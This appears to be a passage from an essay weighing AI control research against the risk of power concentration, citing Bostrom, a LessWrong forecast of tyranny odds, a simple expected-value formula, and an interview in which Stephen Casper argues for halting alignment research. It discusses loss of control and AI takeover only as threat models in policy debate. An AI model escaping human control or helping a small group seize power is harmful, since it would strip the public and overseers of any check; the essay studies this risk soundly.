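It is also a mistake to wait until engineers have solved control before asking who should be in charge. Bostrom says in chapter 14 that the leading project may become harder to persuade to share as the finish approaches, because it becomes surer that it is ahead. The question would then come up when the project's owner had the least need to listen. Someone can therefore consider control the more urgent problem and still want binding limits now on whoever will control the AI.

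### How obedience adds to the owner's power

The main reply to putting control first is that the two problems are linked. A ruler who half-trusts his AI has to employ people to check its work, and some of them may object to what he is doing. The more obedient the AI becomes, the fewer of these people he needs. Research on control therefore makes loss of control less likely but makes the AI more useful to whoever holds it, including someone who has stolen it.

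One recent forecast separates this risk from the risk of losing control. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, posted on the forum LessWrong, nonplus (2026) estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend. Few others have tried to estimate how likely things are to go wrong once people have solved control, and neither the race model nor Ord's table does so. The author admits that the 23% figure combines gut feelings with a simple model that also relies on gut feelings, so it is an informed guess at best.

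Heads of government account for most of the risk in this forecast. The two likeliest routes are that an autocracy gets ahead of democratic countries in AI, or that the elected leader of a democracy teams up with a top AI company. Routes that involve only the head of a company add up to about 8%, mainly because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. This complicates some remedies, such as Bostrom's openness about capabilities, which would help a government take over a project in time to restrain its owner but could also strengthen the kind of controller that nonplus fears most.

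Whether more obedience is worth having depends on how bad a tyranny would be. Give a good outcome a value of 1, human extinction after a loss of control a value of 0, and a permanent tyranny a value of −*t*. If the chance that a controlled AI leads to a good outcome is *g*, and tyranny is the only alternative, then solving control is worth

*g* − (1 − *g*) × *t*.

This is positive only if *t* is less than *g* / (1 − *g*). If *g* is 50%, solving control is worthwhile only if a tyranny would be less bad than a good future would be good. If every outcome in the forecast's 23% counts as a tyranny and every other outcome counts as good, *g* is 77% and *t* can be as high as about 3.3. This assumption is crude, since 25 people might rule well and a larger group might rule badly. Still, someone can accept the reply and support research on control, as long as tyranny is fairly unlikely or not too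 much worse than extinction.

Stephen Casper, an AI researcher who is joining the Harvard Kennedy School, draws a more radical conclusion. In *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, an interview with Liron Shapira, who hosts a programme about AI risk, Casper says he would like to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems "with their creators' goals". He worries less about a rogue superintelligence than about a few companies controlling very powerful AI while the public grows weaker. In terms of the calculation, he thinks loss of control is less likely than Soares does, and misuse of control more likely.

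Shapira objects that he already has enough to do persuading people that alignment teams do too little, without having to explain that they cause harm. Casper also supports a pause in AI development, and his position depends on it. If companies stopped only alignment research and kept building more powerful systems, they would still concentrate power in their own hands for as long as the systems obeyed, and they would know less about how to prevent the systems from taking that power.
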